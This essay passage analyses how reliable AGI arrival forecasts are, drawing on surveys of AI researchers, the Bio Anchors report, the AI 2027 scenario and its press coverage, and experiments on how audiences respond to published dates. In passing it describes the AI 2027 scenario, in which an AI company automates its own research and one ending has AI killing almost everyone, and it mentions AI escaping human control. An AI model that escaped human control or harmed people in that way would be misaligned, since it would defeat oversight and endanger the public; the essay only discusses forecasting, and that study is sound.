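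*When words hurt* describes three possible explanations, and each would have a different consequence for a forecaster:

- If the contents of the description interfere with memory, a stated "2032" might get in the way of what the forecaster had noticed about AI.
- If describing changes how people think, the forecaster might start examining features one at a time and lose her impression of the whole.
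- If describing makes witnesses more reluctant to choose anybody, their judgement may be no worse. A forecaster affected in this way would hedge more.

A view about AGI differs from the memory of a face, however, because people recognise faces without words and have few good words for them. They form views about AGI largely by reading, arguing and looking at measurements, so the material is already in words and numbers before anyone asks for a probability. The witness has also seen the face in question, while a forecaster cannot yet know when AGI will arrive.

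Explaining a judgement doesn't always make it worse. Sieck (1999) reviews research on both sides and says that explanation can improve performance when it leads people to give more weight to what is relevant. The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* describes a popular argument that people deliberate badly about complex decisions because they can hold only about seven pieces of information in mind. That argument applies to deliberating entirely in one's head, but a forecaster can write the information down.

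The wider case for unconscious judgement is also in dispute. Dewey's *Balancing the evidential scales for the mental unconscious* reviews a 2023 book in which the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks argue that much of the evidence for it fails to replicate. Verbal overshadowing did replicate, so their criticism doesn't apply to every result that favours intuition.

### When a hunch deserves trust

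In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein published *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. Kahneman was known for his work on errors of judgement, and Klein for studying firefighters and other experts who make good decisions quickly. They agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust if she works in an environment regular enough to contain reliable cues and has had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn them. They also agreed that feeling confident is a poor sign that either condition holds.

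Someone who forecasts the arrival of AGI meets neither of the two conditions that Yudkowsky's fielder meets. Kahneman and Klein also point out that a professional can be skilled at some parts of a job and have no skill at others. An engineer who has trained dozens of AI models may have excellent intuition about whether next month's model will work. She could easily assume that her intuition is just as good about when AI will transform the economy, which also depends on laws, investment and how fast companies change.

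The same conditions apply to numbers. The superforecasters could make fine distinctions on questions where they had practised and seen results, but nobody should assume they could do the same on AGI.

When intuition is untrained, a simple formula often does better. The psychologist Paul Meehl argued this in 1954, and in 2000 William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies that compared experts with formulas or statistical rules, mostly in medicine and psychology. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and the experts did clearly better in only a small minority of studies. Friedman and colleagues also accept that experts often struggle to outperform simple algorithms, but they still find useful detail in the numbers people give.

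This supports Yudkowsky's rule that numbers should come from numbers, but it counts somewhat against his preference for intuition. It also gives AGI forecasters little help, because researchers usually build such a formula from many past cases with known outcomes, and no past cases of AGI exist. A forecaster can extrapolate a trend, as the AI Futures Project does, but she has to use her judgement to choose the trend and decide how far it must go.

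### Forecasts years ahead

On average, people in the Good Judgment Project made their forecasts 76 days before the question closed. The end of 2030 is now about twenty times as far away. The researchers found that precision remained useful at the longer horizons in their data, but they say the data can't show whether this holds for forecasts several years ahead.

Evidence about longer periods is scarce. Luke Muehlhauser reviewed it for Open Philanthropy in 2019 and found that old long-range forecasts were often too vague to grade and rarely included probabilities. This makes it hard to say whether long-range intuitions are accurate.

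In 1988 and 1997 Philip Tetlock, who helped to lead the Good Judgment Project, asked experts for probabilities of events over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. He and his colleagues later checked the forecasts and reported that specialists had beaten generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. So expertise can help with forecasts decades ahead on some subjects. But both subjects were slow-moving and had a long history, and neither result shows whether the specialists would have judged better without giving numbers.

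Some people doubt that a probability can apply to a unique event. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) mention the reply that every event is unique in some way, and that the answer depends on what one compares it with. The comparison is fairly obvious for an election. For AGI, one person may compare it with earlier software, another with the industrial revolution and another with the evolution of humans, and they could all reason carefully and reach very different dates.

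None of these experiments compared people who state a date for AGI with people who keep it to themselves. A direct test could use bets to grade expectations that people haven't stated. A researcher could let people choose between winning $100 if an AI passes a certain test by June and winning $100 if they draw a white ball from an urn in which 30 of the 100 balls are white. Someone who chooses the urn is acting as if the AI's chance is below 30%, even if she has never put a number on it. The researcher could repeat this with many questions about the coming year, ask a random half of the participants to write down a percentage before each choice, and see which half won more money. If the people who wrote nothing did better, that would be good evidence for Yudkowsky's claim as it applies to short-range forecasts of AI. He would still have to argue that it holds for the arrival of AGI, where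 people get far less practice.

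## How reliable stated arrival dates have been

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI venues. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When they were asked a very similar question, which differed mainly in asking about occupations instead of tasks, the date was 2116.

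### One question asked in several ways

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines "high-level machine intelligence" as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" means that machines could be built to do the same for every occupation. Both questions are about what is feasible, whether or not any company does it. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. The question about tasks went to 1,714 people and the one about occupations to 774. The researchers assigned the questions at random, so differences between the two groups probably don't explain the gap between their answers.

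*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a similar gap in the 2016 survey, so the gap isn't limited to one year. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the results of a fourth survey, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

| Survey | Even chance for every task | Even chance for every occupation | Gap |
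|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Grace and colleagues don't know why the occupations question drew later dates than the tasks question. People who got the occupations question had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about a job that seemed hard to automate may have pushed their dates back. Only the tasks question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and some people may have answered about adoption despite the instructions. The blogger thezvi asks in *AI Impacts Survey* whether these researchers really expect life to go on as normal for generations after AI can do everything better than people, including AI research.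 He suspects that they chose not to think hard about it.

The answers also depended on whether the survey asked for years or probabilities. According to AI Impacts, half of the people who got the tasks question were asked how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half were asked for the chance within 10, 20 and 40 years. Both versions ask for points on the same curve, so they should agree. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports that, in the raw answers, the median person asked for years put an even chance 20 years away, while the median person asked for probabilities gave a 30% chance within 20 years. After Grace and colleagues fitted curves to the answers, the even-chance date was 17 years away in one version and 34 in the other. They don't know which is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight.

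Anyone with a private estimate can repeat this test by writing down the year by which they think AGI is as likely as not to have arrived, then asking themselves a week later how likely AGI is by that year. If their answer isn't roughly 50%, their opinion was less definite than they thought.

Median years are particularly unstable when a forecaster spreads her probability over a long period. In Adamczewski's reconstruction of the occupations curve, the probability reaches 20% in 2051 and 50% in 2110, so it rises by about half a percentage point a year. If all forecasters raised their probabilities by five percentage points, the median would come about ten years earlier. This may partly explain why, between 2022 and 2023, the date for all tasks moved 13 years and the date for all occupations 48 years, while the dates for 32 specific tasks moved by an average of only one year. Such a change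 sounds much less dramatic when reported as "the chance by 2050 went from 15% to 20%" than as "the date moved by a decade".

The date also depends on how the analyst combines the answers. Adamczewski merges the two questions, uses the median researcher's probability instead of the average, and gets a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The same survey can therefore give a 50% chance by 2047, 2073 or 2116. He has very low confidence that using the median is an improvement, and combining two contradictory answers doesn't explain the contradiction. But he makes a good case for showing how much the researchers disagreed. A quarter of them put the chance of full automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. He also finds that the 2047 date, for tasks, has been reported far more widely.

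The answers also depend on who is surveyed. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three conferences and found that those at the one devoted to human-level AI expected it sooner and were less uncertain. In the 2023 survey, respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the other respondents. The fourth survey probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less in the places where AI Impacts finds its respondents. That could make its dates too late or too early, depending on whether insiders are better informed or more excitable. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) interviewed 25 researchers and found that the academics were more sceptical of explosive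 growth than the people at the leading AI companies.

Most of these surveys use a new sample each time, so they can't show whether individuals change their minds. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that included people who had also answered in 2016. The date by which they saw an even chance of human-level AI had moved from 2062 to 2076, although the group was small and the change wasn't statistically significant. Researchers surveyed in 2019 also expected an AI to write a bestselling novel by 2034, whereas those surveyed in 2016 had expected it by 2059. People can evidently expect AI to master a particular task sooner without expecting human-level AI sooner.

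A report can also misstate people's forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which presents its expert panel, originally reported the answers to one question as the panel's own probabilities, when the question had asked people to predict what the panel would conclude. The institute corrected the report after a reader pointed out the error.

### Old predictions and one large model

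In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, some from the 1950s. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were made. Experts' predictions were similar to amateurs', and both were similar to predictions that had already failed. This is better evidence than Yudkowsky offered for the rule that strong AI is always thirty years away, although the most common prediction was closer to twenty.

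The collection shows that expertise in AI, without a method, made little detectable difference to the predictions. It includes only published predictions, and people who expect nothing for a century may not write about it. It also doesn't show that a guess of twenty years must be wrong. Someone who made that guess in 2012 was predicting 2032, which many forecasters would now call reasonable.

In her Bio Anchors report, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the techniques of 2020. She based the estimate on several comparisons with biology, such as the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, and all the computation evolution performed in producing brains. She weighted and combined these comparisons, which gave a very wide range of possible requirements. She then projected how fast computing would get cheaper, how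 much more developers would spend on it, and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the computation needed. Her probability of transformative AI by a given year was the weighted share of the range that somebody could afford by then.

A simplified version shows how much the arrival date depends on each projection. Suppose training a transformative model takes ten billion times the computing power available for a training run in 2020, which is about 33 doublings. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, spending doubles every two years and better algorithms halve the requirement every two and a half years, developers gain 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.3 doublings a year and reach the target in about 26 years, around 2046. If better algorithms instead halve the requirement every eight months, which is close to what later studies of language models found, developers gain 2.4 doublings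 a year and reach it in about 14 years, around 2034. An error in that one projection moves the date by 12 years, even if the others are right.

Scott Alexander thinks this is roughly what happened to the real report. In a 2026 post-mortem, he concluded that Cotra had badly underestimated algorithmic progress and that most of her other inputs had held up. She had relied on the only existing study of the subject and estimated on the low side when she applied it. Alexander thinks her date would still have been far too late if she had estimated on the high side.

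Her median of about 2050 is decades away, so nobody can grade it yet. But people can already check the inputs to her model and correct the one that was wrong while keeping the rest, which they couldn't do with an intuition. Karnofsky's own median was about 2060, and if that proves too late, he may never know whether he misjudged algorithms, spending or how hard intelligence is to build. Being able to correct inputs separately is the best reply to Yudkowsky's advice to throw such models away. He would answer that accurate inputs are useless if the comparison with brains is meaningless, and correcting the inputs doesn't show whether it is.

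Some of Alexander's readers doubted his diagnosis. One suggested that Cotra may have unintentionally favoured a date that sounded respectable. If she had estimated algorithmic progress correctly, she might have adjusted something else until the answer looked sensible. The reader noted that when Cotra later shortened her timelines, she listed about five changes to the model and attributed them largely to further thought and conversation rather than to events. Alexander replied that she had little choice about the most important input, because there was no other study she could have used.

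Neither can prove the point, since nobody can rerun 2020 with a different study. But the five later changes show that a careful person could have reached an earlier date. Modellers tend to look hardest for mistakes when an answer surprises them, so a result that sounds right may get less checking than it needs. Publishing the inputs lets other people check it.

### Grading the newer forecasts

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) of the AI Futures Project likewise admit "huge weaknesses" in the earlier version of their model. It predicted when the Automated Coder would arrive from METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. But nobody knew what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagreed about how sharply the trend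 should speed up, and that choice alone could produce vastly different dates. The group therefore added methods based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on AI companies' revenue.

These faults are more troubling than Cotra's because she gave a wrong value for a measurable quantity, whereas the AI Futures Project had no good way to connect its measurements with the event it was predicting. Yet the group's dates barely moved after it improved the model. The different methods may really support the same years. Or the forecasters' general judgement may have largely shaped the dates all along, and they may have accepted new methods more readily when the results looked familiar.

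Early in 2026 the group also graded what *AI 2027* had predicted for 2025. On the things it could measure, progress had run at very roughly 65% of the predicted pace, so a year of the scenario was taking about 18 months. Most other people had underestimated progress. When Todd scored forecasts against the 18 months to October 2026, he found that superforecasters and the general public had greatly underestimated the pace, AI experts had underestimated it by less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Anyone who heard a company leader promise something in six months and assumed it would take six to 18 months would have done pretty well. Todd also found that his own figures had been too low. He had calculated them in March 2025 by extending the trend to the end of 2026, and readers had accused him of believing company hype.

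The Forecasting Research Institute found the same weakness in its 2022 tournament. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. Both groups also underestimated progress on several standard tests. Christiano's 8% is close to the experts' figure, and Yudkowsky's 16% looks better than either group's. Success at forecasting elections and wars evidently didn't transfer well to AI, which weakens the case for extending Alexander's trust in Samotsvety to its forecasts about AGI.

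This record does not show that company leaders will be right about AGI. Their successes all come from the same period of fast progress, when anyone who habitually predicts fast progress will look skilled on every question at once. Passing a test is also a different kind of event from transforming an economy. Still, most of the recent errors were predictions of dates that turned out to be too late, which weakens the case for dismissing early dates on the grounds that forecasters always exaggerate.

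### How many opinions are there?

Expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted under human direction. Sarma and colleagues think this agreement makes the evidence stronger because the methods are independent. The methods are only partly independent, because forecasters read one another's work. Sarma and colleagues thank Cotra, Kokotajlo and Arvind Narayanan, a prominent critic of AI forecasts, for their comments, which shows how few people do this work.

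Averaging many forecasts helps less when the forecasters share errors. If *n* forecasts are equally good and the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is *r*, their average is only as accurate as that of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent forecasts. With a hundred forecasters and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two. Adding a thousand more such forecasters would hardly improve the average. Nobody has measured the correlation for AI timelines, but people who read the same few reports and talk to one another could easily share half of their error.

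A student who adopts the median estimate of ten well-informed people will probably do better than if she relied on her own first guess. But it is misleading to count her as an eleventh independent opinion. She could prevent this by giving both her estimate from before she heard anyone else's and her current one.

Numbers can also influence people who don't mean to defer to them. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates estimated the risk of extinction from AI. Those who had first seen the odds of various unlikely events gave much lower estimates, and the answers differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. AI researchers probably know too much for their answers to vary that widely, and a date has less room to vary than a tiny probability. But a person who has just read "2027" will probably still be influenced by it when estimating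 a year.

The AI researchers in the large surveys give such different answers that they don't seem to be copying one another very closely. They may not realise how much they disagree. In 2023, only 10% thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about when high-level machine intelligence would exist, and 44% said "not much".

### Who gains from an early date?

In 2019 the researcher Jessica Taylor published an essay that called short AI timelines a scam. She argued that AI businesses gain from making their technology sound imminent, that people in the field discourage blunt public criticism of the field's methods, and that the result misleads everyone else, though she didn't mean that people were knowingly lying. She also objected when people said their reasons were too dangerous to discuss, since outsiders then have to take the date on trust.

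Alexander objected that she could have written an equally compelling essay to prove a bias towards long timelines. Most of the people he knew who expected AI soon worked for nonprofits, so he could infer little about them from the motives of businesses. Another participant said AI researchers had good reason to sound cautious, because the field had lost its funding when earlier excitement collapsed and many researchers saw distant dates as more scientific. Someone else replied that universities and nonprofits also gain when a new technology seems dangerous, because more people want their advice.

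Taylor answered that she had singled out short timelines because they seemed important and she couldn't cover everything in one essay. That is reasonable, but anyone who wants to correct a forecast for bias needs to know which bias is larger, and can't learn that from a list of pressures towards short timelines alone. The reader who doubted Alexander's post-mortem suspected that concern for respectability had pushed Cotra towards a date that was too late. In 2025 a participant in the original discussion admitted to having been far too pessimistic about AI's practical and economic effects. The participant wrote that the people promoting AI in 2019 had been right about the direction, whatever their incentives.

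A forecaster's incentives are a good reason to ask for their evidence, but not to adjust the date they give. One commenter suggested that people who can't reveal everything could still publish their probabilities and say roughly how much rests on arguments they won't share and how much on ordinary considerations such as past trends. Readers could then at least check the ordinary considerations.

### Reference class, theory and track record

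In a 2024 essay, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the more basic objection that forecasters can't justify the probabilities they give for human extinction by AI, so governments shouldn't base policy on them. They argued that a forecaster can justify a probability by counting similar past events, as insurers do with car accidents, or by calculating it from a theory, as astronomers do with asteroids. She can also rely on her own judgement, if she has a record of being right about similar things. They saw no similar events, adequate theory or relevant record for extinction by AI.

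The lack of similar events is nearly as serious a problem for forecasting arrival dates, because a forecast depends so much on what the forecaster compares AGI with. Transformative AI is slightly easier to forecast than AGI because it also has to change the world, and earlier technologies give some idea of how long that takes. Sarma and colleagues note that electricity took decades to raise productivity measurably. People who expect AI to solve its own deployment problems think the comparison is misleading.

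Theory is more useful for forecasting dates than for forecasting extinction. Researchers have found fairly regular relationships between computing power and model performance, and they can project the supply of computing power some years ahead. They have nothing comparable for forecasting whether an AI would kill everyone. But they can't tell from those relationships what level of performance amounts to AGI, and the AI Futures Project had the same problem with its time horizons. A forecast of next year's computing power therefore deserves considerably more trust than an AGI forecast based on it.

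Forecasts of AGI's arrival and forecasts of extinction differ most in how well a track record can test them. Suppose one person gives AGI a 20% annual chance and another gives it 3%. If five years pass without AGI, the evidence favours the second person by about 2.6 to 1, because they had given that outcome a probability of 86% and the first person only 33%. Now suppose two people put the annual chance of extinction at 0.1% and 0.01%. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to compare their forecasts, and five years without it would favour the lower number by less than half a percent, even though the other number is ten times higher.

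People who forecast arrival dates can also practise on nearer events, though they have only just begun. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, written with the AI Futures Project and AI Digest, grades the forecasts from a survey that people can take again each year. Sarma and colleagues still list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore weaker against forecasts of arrival dates than against forecasts of extinction, but it is still a strong objection to precise dates. The evidence might justify a minister in treating a 20% annual chance differently from a 3% one, but it does not justify planning differently for 2031 than for 2033.

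## What published dates do to audiences

Forecasters can't control what readers remember from a forecast, which is often just a year. Readers may mistake that year for a firm prediction, and may stop listening to the forecaster if it passes without transformative AI. A date that seems close may lead some people to build AI faster and others to prepare for its arrival. The evidence that people misread dates is much better than the evidence for the other three effects.

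### How a scenario became a prediction

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes month by month how an American company automates its own research and has a superintelligence by December 2027. In one of its two endings, AI kills almost everyone in 2030. Nearly a million people visited the website in the first few weeks. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says this was far more attention than he expected. He thinks the name was one reason so many people focused on the date. He is glad that many readers came to believe AGI could arrive quickly, but some fixated on exactly 2027, and others were annoyed to learn that 2027 wasn't the authors' median.

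*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* quotes a footnote in AI 2027 which said that the authors' medians were somewhat later and that the scenario showed "something like our mode". The footnote didn't mention that the lead author, Kokotajlo, had a median of 2028, which means he thought AGI would more likely than not arrive after 2027, the year in the title.

A detailed scenario can easily have events happen earlier than its authors' median forecast. Someone whose list of project steps adds up to four months may sensibly promise the work in six, because something unpredictable usually goes wrong. Lifland describes a related problem. If a dramatic event has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who always picks the most likely outcome will never include it, although it has about a 67% chance of happening within three years. The whole scenario can therefore be improbable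 even if every step in it is likely.

Kokotajlo has said that his first choice of title was "What 2027 Looks Like", and that discussions with others convinced him it should be short and contain the number 27. He now thinks "What Superintelligence Looks Like" would have been better. One defender of the published title replied that it summed up the scenario cleanly and that no alternative would have attracted as much attention. Lifland says attention wasn't an explicit reason for choosing the year. He considers it fair to build a scenario around the modal year if it falls between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles of the forecast and the authors are open about what they have done. The year 2027 probably passed that test for Kokotajlo, but a title is too short to explain how the year was chosen, and many people saw only the title.

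The authors then moved their median forecasts to later dates. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives the history of their medians for AGI, defined as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive work.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, first draft begun | 2027 | 2038 |
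| April 2025, publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Around the turn of the year, newspapers reported the change as a delay to the end of the world. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* begins by saying that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) calls him a "Leading AI Doomsayer". TechCentral.ie reported that the team now expected AI to write code autonomously in the early 2030s "rather than in 2027", and superintelligence in 2034.

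AI Futures Project objected to several such articles, including ones in the Guardian, the Independent and the Daily Mirror. Some implied that the authors had once been confident about 2027. Several compared the old modal year with a new median, or with the new model's output when every input was set to its median. They also attributed the model's default dates to Kokotajlo, although those dates came from Lifland's inputs, as noted on the website.

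These mistakes made the change look much larger than it was. A reader who compared the scenario's date for superintelligence, December 2027, with the reported 2034 would think the date had slipped by more than six years. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved about two and a half years later since publication, and his modal year about one year later. His median had moved much further between 2018 and the end of 2022, when it became earlier, going from about 2070 to 2027, though the 2070 figure is a rough estimate based on a probability he once gave on Metaculus.

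The newspapers were only partly to blame. AI Futures Project admits that it hadn't prominently displayed its old medians or its new mode. Kokotajlo had also said publicly that progress was slower than in the scenario. The Independent quoted that statement, his new estimate of "around 2030" and his warning that the estimate was very uncertain. A journalist could report all of that accurately under a headline about a delay. The group has since added a paragraph about uncertainty to the scenario's foreword and made Kokotajlo's inputs the default on its website. One reader also wanted it to rename the scenario something like "If AI was 2027". Kokotajlo thought that would be very expensive and would repeat what the authors had said from the start, but he didn't rule it out.

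Kokotajlo and Lifland later moved their dates earlier again. Anyone who read in January that the danger was postponed and then stopped following the subject would have missed this change.

### If the year passes quietly

Misreading a forecast also makes its failure look worse. In the AXRP interview, Lifland said that Kokotajlo at the time gave about a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2027. Suppose a sceptic gave 2%. If 2027 ended without AGI, the evidence would favour the sceptic by only 0.98 / 0.80, or about 1.2 to 1. For a reader who had taken the title to mean that Kokotajlo was 90% sure, the ratio would be 0.98 / 0.10, or nearly 10 to 1, and Kokotajlo would lose much more credibility with that reader than his actual forecast warranted.

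Research on false alarms is mainly about weather warnings, and its findings are mixed. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared casualties from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 with how often earlier warnings in the same areas had been false. Expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher when the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, presumably because people had become slower to take shelter. But Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied residents of the Carolina coast who had faced two hurricane warnings in the summer of 1996, and found that the earlier false alarm had little influence on whether people evacuated for the second storm.

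In a 2015 experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, participants repeatedly decided whether to treat a town's roads against ice, and lost money if they guessed wrong. Slightly reducing the number of false alarms did little to make them follow the advice they were given. Giving them the probability of freezing made them follow it more often and make better decisions. People who are told there is a 30% chance of ice have no reason to feel misled if the roads stay dry.

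These studies suggest that repeated false alarms can lead to deaths, but not that one failed warning permanently destroys trust. They also concern dangers that everyone knows are real. People still believe in hurricanes after one misses their town, but they may decide that AGI will never arrive if a forecast of 2027 turns out to be wrong. People might also be more forgiving of a forecaster who admits the mistake than of one who quietly changes the date, though none of the three studies tested that.

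Some published predictions will soon be tested. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expects Anthropic's prediction to be clearly falsified by mid-2027. It also finds Anthropic unclear about the probability, since "we expect" sounds like more than 50% but doesn't give a figure. If the prediction fails, critics will have to judge how wrong Anthropic was without knowing how confident it was.

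Even if a forecast misses its date, however, AI may have advanced a lot by then. Redwood Research expects that by early 2027 AI will succeed more often than not at tasks that would take a skilled research engineer a full day. One participant in the argument about the title *AI 2027* thought that nobody would hold the year against the authors if, by the end of 2027, AI had become so impressive that nobody considered it a normal technology, and that if AI had stalled instead, calling the scenario *AI 2029* wouldn't have helped them. That seems right about the authors' reputation, but a government that had passed an emergency law for 2027 would still have to defend it in 2028.

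### Could a short date speed up AI?

Some people worried about AI don't understand why others want to convince the public that it will arrive soon. An investor who believes this but doesn't believe AI is dangerous may expect to make a fortune and put money into the companies building it. A government may conclude that its rival is about to build it first. Either reaction could make AI arrive sooner, leaving less time to make it safe.

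The argument is plausible, but the investor has to learn something new from the forecast and have enough money to affect the pace. One researcher worried about this before publishing a paper on short timelines, but later reported little sign that it had happened. According to the researcher, venture capitalists who took the paper seriously mostly wanted to fund start-ups that build products on existing models, because few of them could afford to invest in the leading companies. The researcher also noticed no jump in the share price of the AI chipmaker Nvidia, and found that people who took short timelines seriously nearly always became concerned about the risks too. This is one person's impression of the people who got in touch, and the researcher had an obvious reason to hope the paper had done no harm. Share prices also move for so many reasons that a small effect from the paper would not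 be noticeable.

*Situational Awareness* is a clearer case of a short date attracting money. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published this series of essays in June 2024, arguing that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible and that the United States had to stay ahead of China. He then started an investment fund, which managed more than $1.5 billion by August 2025. But when a fund buys shares in a listed company, it usually buys them from other investors, and the company receives nothing directly. Rising share prices do make it easier for companies to raise money later, so the fund may have sped AI up a little, though nobody has shown that it did.

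The leading companies probably learn least from outsiders' dates, because they have their own. Anthropic made its prediction publicly, and TechCentral.ie reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has set March 2028 as an internal target for an automated AI researcher. Such a target is more likely than an outsider's scenario to change how fast a company works, because staff have to try to meet the target.

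Politicians may learn more, and *AI 2027* gives them reasons both to race and to stop. In the scenario, China steals the American company's best model, and a committee of officials and executives has to decide whether to slow down with China only months behind. Lifland told AXRP that he and his co-authors tried to write an ending in which people took much longer to make AI safe, but couldn't find one that seemed politically realistic. A reader might conclude that countries should negotiate before then, or that the United States must win the race.

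Vice President JD Vance indicated in a May 2025 interview that he had read *AI 2027*. Asked about pausing AI, he worried that China wouldn't pause too and that Americans would end up at the mercy of Chinese AI. Many American politicians already thought this way, so he may not have got the idea from the scenario. But his answer shows that a reader can take the danger seriously and still want to keep developing AI, so forecasters who hope to slow AI down shouldn't assume that a frightening date will have that effect.

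### Does a date create urgency?

People usually accept these risks because they hope a date will make others act, which is why Brundage came to value forecasting. The best experiment on the public provides little evidence that dates have this effect.

In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults. They randomly assigned people to a control group or to one of three groups that read about experts predicting job losses from transformative AI. The three texts differed only in the year they gave, which was 2026, 2030 or 2060. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the texts warned of AI replacing workers from software engineers to nurses. Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own jobs and other people's, rated how worried they were, and gave their views on several policies.

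According to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), shorter timelines generally didn't increase concern about job losses. Nor did they increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a forecast, they found more concern about technological unemployment than in the control group, but no difference in support for policies.

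Only the most distant date, 2060, significantly raised worry about job loss by itself. The researchers suggest that people may have found it more credible than a claim that their jobs would vanish within two years. That is a reasonable guess, but a significant result for 2060 and an insignificant one for 2026 don't prove that the two dates had different effects. The difference could be small and due to chance.

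A survey of this size could also miss modest changes. If the four groups were equal, each had about 610 people. For a policy that half the public supports, a standard test would then have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 8 percentage points between two groups. The experiment would probably have missed a forecast's raising support by 3 points, which might matter in a close vote. Its results do make it unlikely that naming 2026 instead of 2060 produces a large increase in support.

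The participants apparently didn't believe the forecasts enough to change their plans. UC Merced reports that reading them didn't meaningfully change when people expected job losses. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how hard it is to convince people of an early date than of what they would do if convinced. It also concerned jobs, and a warning that AI might escape human control by 2030 could affect people differently. So could hearing the same date from several trusted sources over a year.

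Menon and Zhang didn't have any group read "transformative AI may arrive soon" or "there is a 30% chance by 2030", so their results can't show whether a vague warning would have done worse than naming a year, or whether a probability would have done better. Those comparisons matter most to someone deciding how to phrase a forecast.

Forecasters who want to create urgency may also fear that admitting uncertainty will make people distrust them. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested a similar idea in 2020 in five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Some participants read a figure, such as the number of people out of work, with no mention of uncertainty. Others read it with a numerical range, or with a statement in words that the true figure might be higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty, but the range reduced their trust in the figure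 and its source only slightly, while the statement in words reduced it more.

Those results are encouraging for anyone who prefers "10% by 2028, 50% by 2034" to "2034". But the experiments used fairly narrow ranges, and they were about facts that someone could in principle establish. Nobody knows whether readers would be as tolerant of a forecast whose range covers thirty years. They might well conclude, unfairly but not absurdly, that the forecaster knows nothing.

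### What to stake on a date

In March 2025, before *AI 2027* came out, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in *What if the timelines are correct?* that he wanted to be more forthright about his belief that powerful AI would arrive soon, probably during the current presidential administration. He held back because he was wary of recommending policies that would make sense only if he was right.

Until then he had recommended what he calls "no regret" actions, which help whether powerful AI arrives in 2030, 2035 or 2040. He wanted independent organisations to test AI systems, governments to monitor AI's effects on the economy, and AI companies to improve their security. He also wanted investment in chip factories and power stations. He thought these measures would almost certainly be too little if powerful AI came at the end of 2026 or in 2027.

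The stronger measures Clark considered could all be damaging mistakes if AI came later. Extreme security would make life miserable for staff at AI companies and slow their research, and the companies might abandon it after a few years. Requiring outsiders to test AI before release would cause delays and could provoke a political backlash, as a proposed Californian law did in 2024. Dramatic public demonstrations of how people could misuse AI might finally get politicians' attention, but if the misuse never happened, Clark feared people would see him as an alarmist and ignore later warnings. The demonstrations might also give criminals ideas. He didn't claim to know which risks were worth taking and asked for a wider, more open discussion.

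Clark's distinction is useful, but his list shows how much it depends on what a person fears. Building chip factories and power stations is a "no regret" policy for someone who wants the United States to have the resources to build AI. Someone who thinks AI is already arriving too fast might regret it more than anything else on either list. The construction would also help companies like Clark's. A government therefore can't choose a policy from an early date alone, and people who agree on the date may recommend opposite policies.

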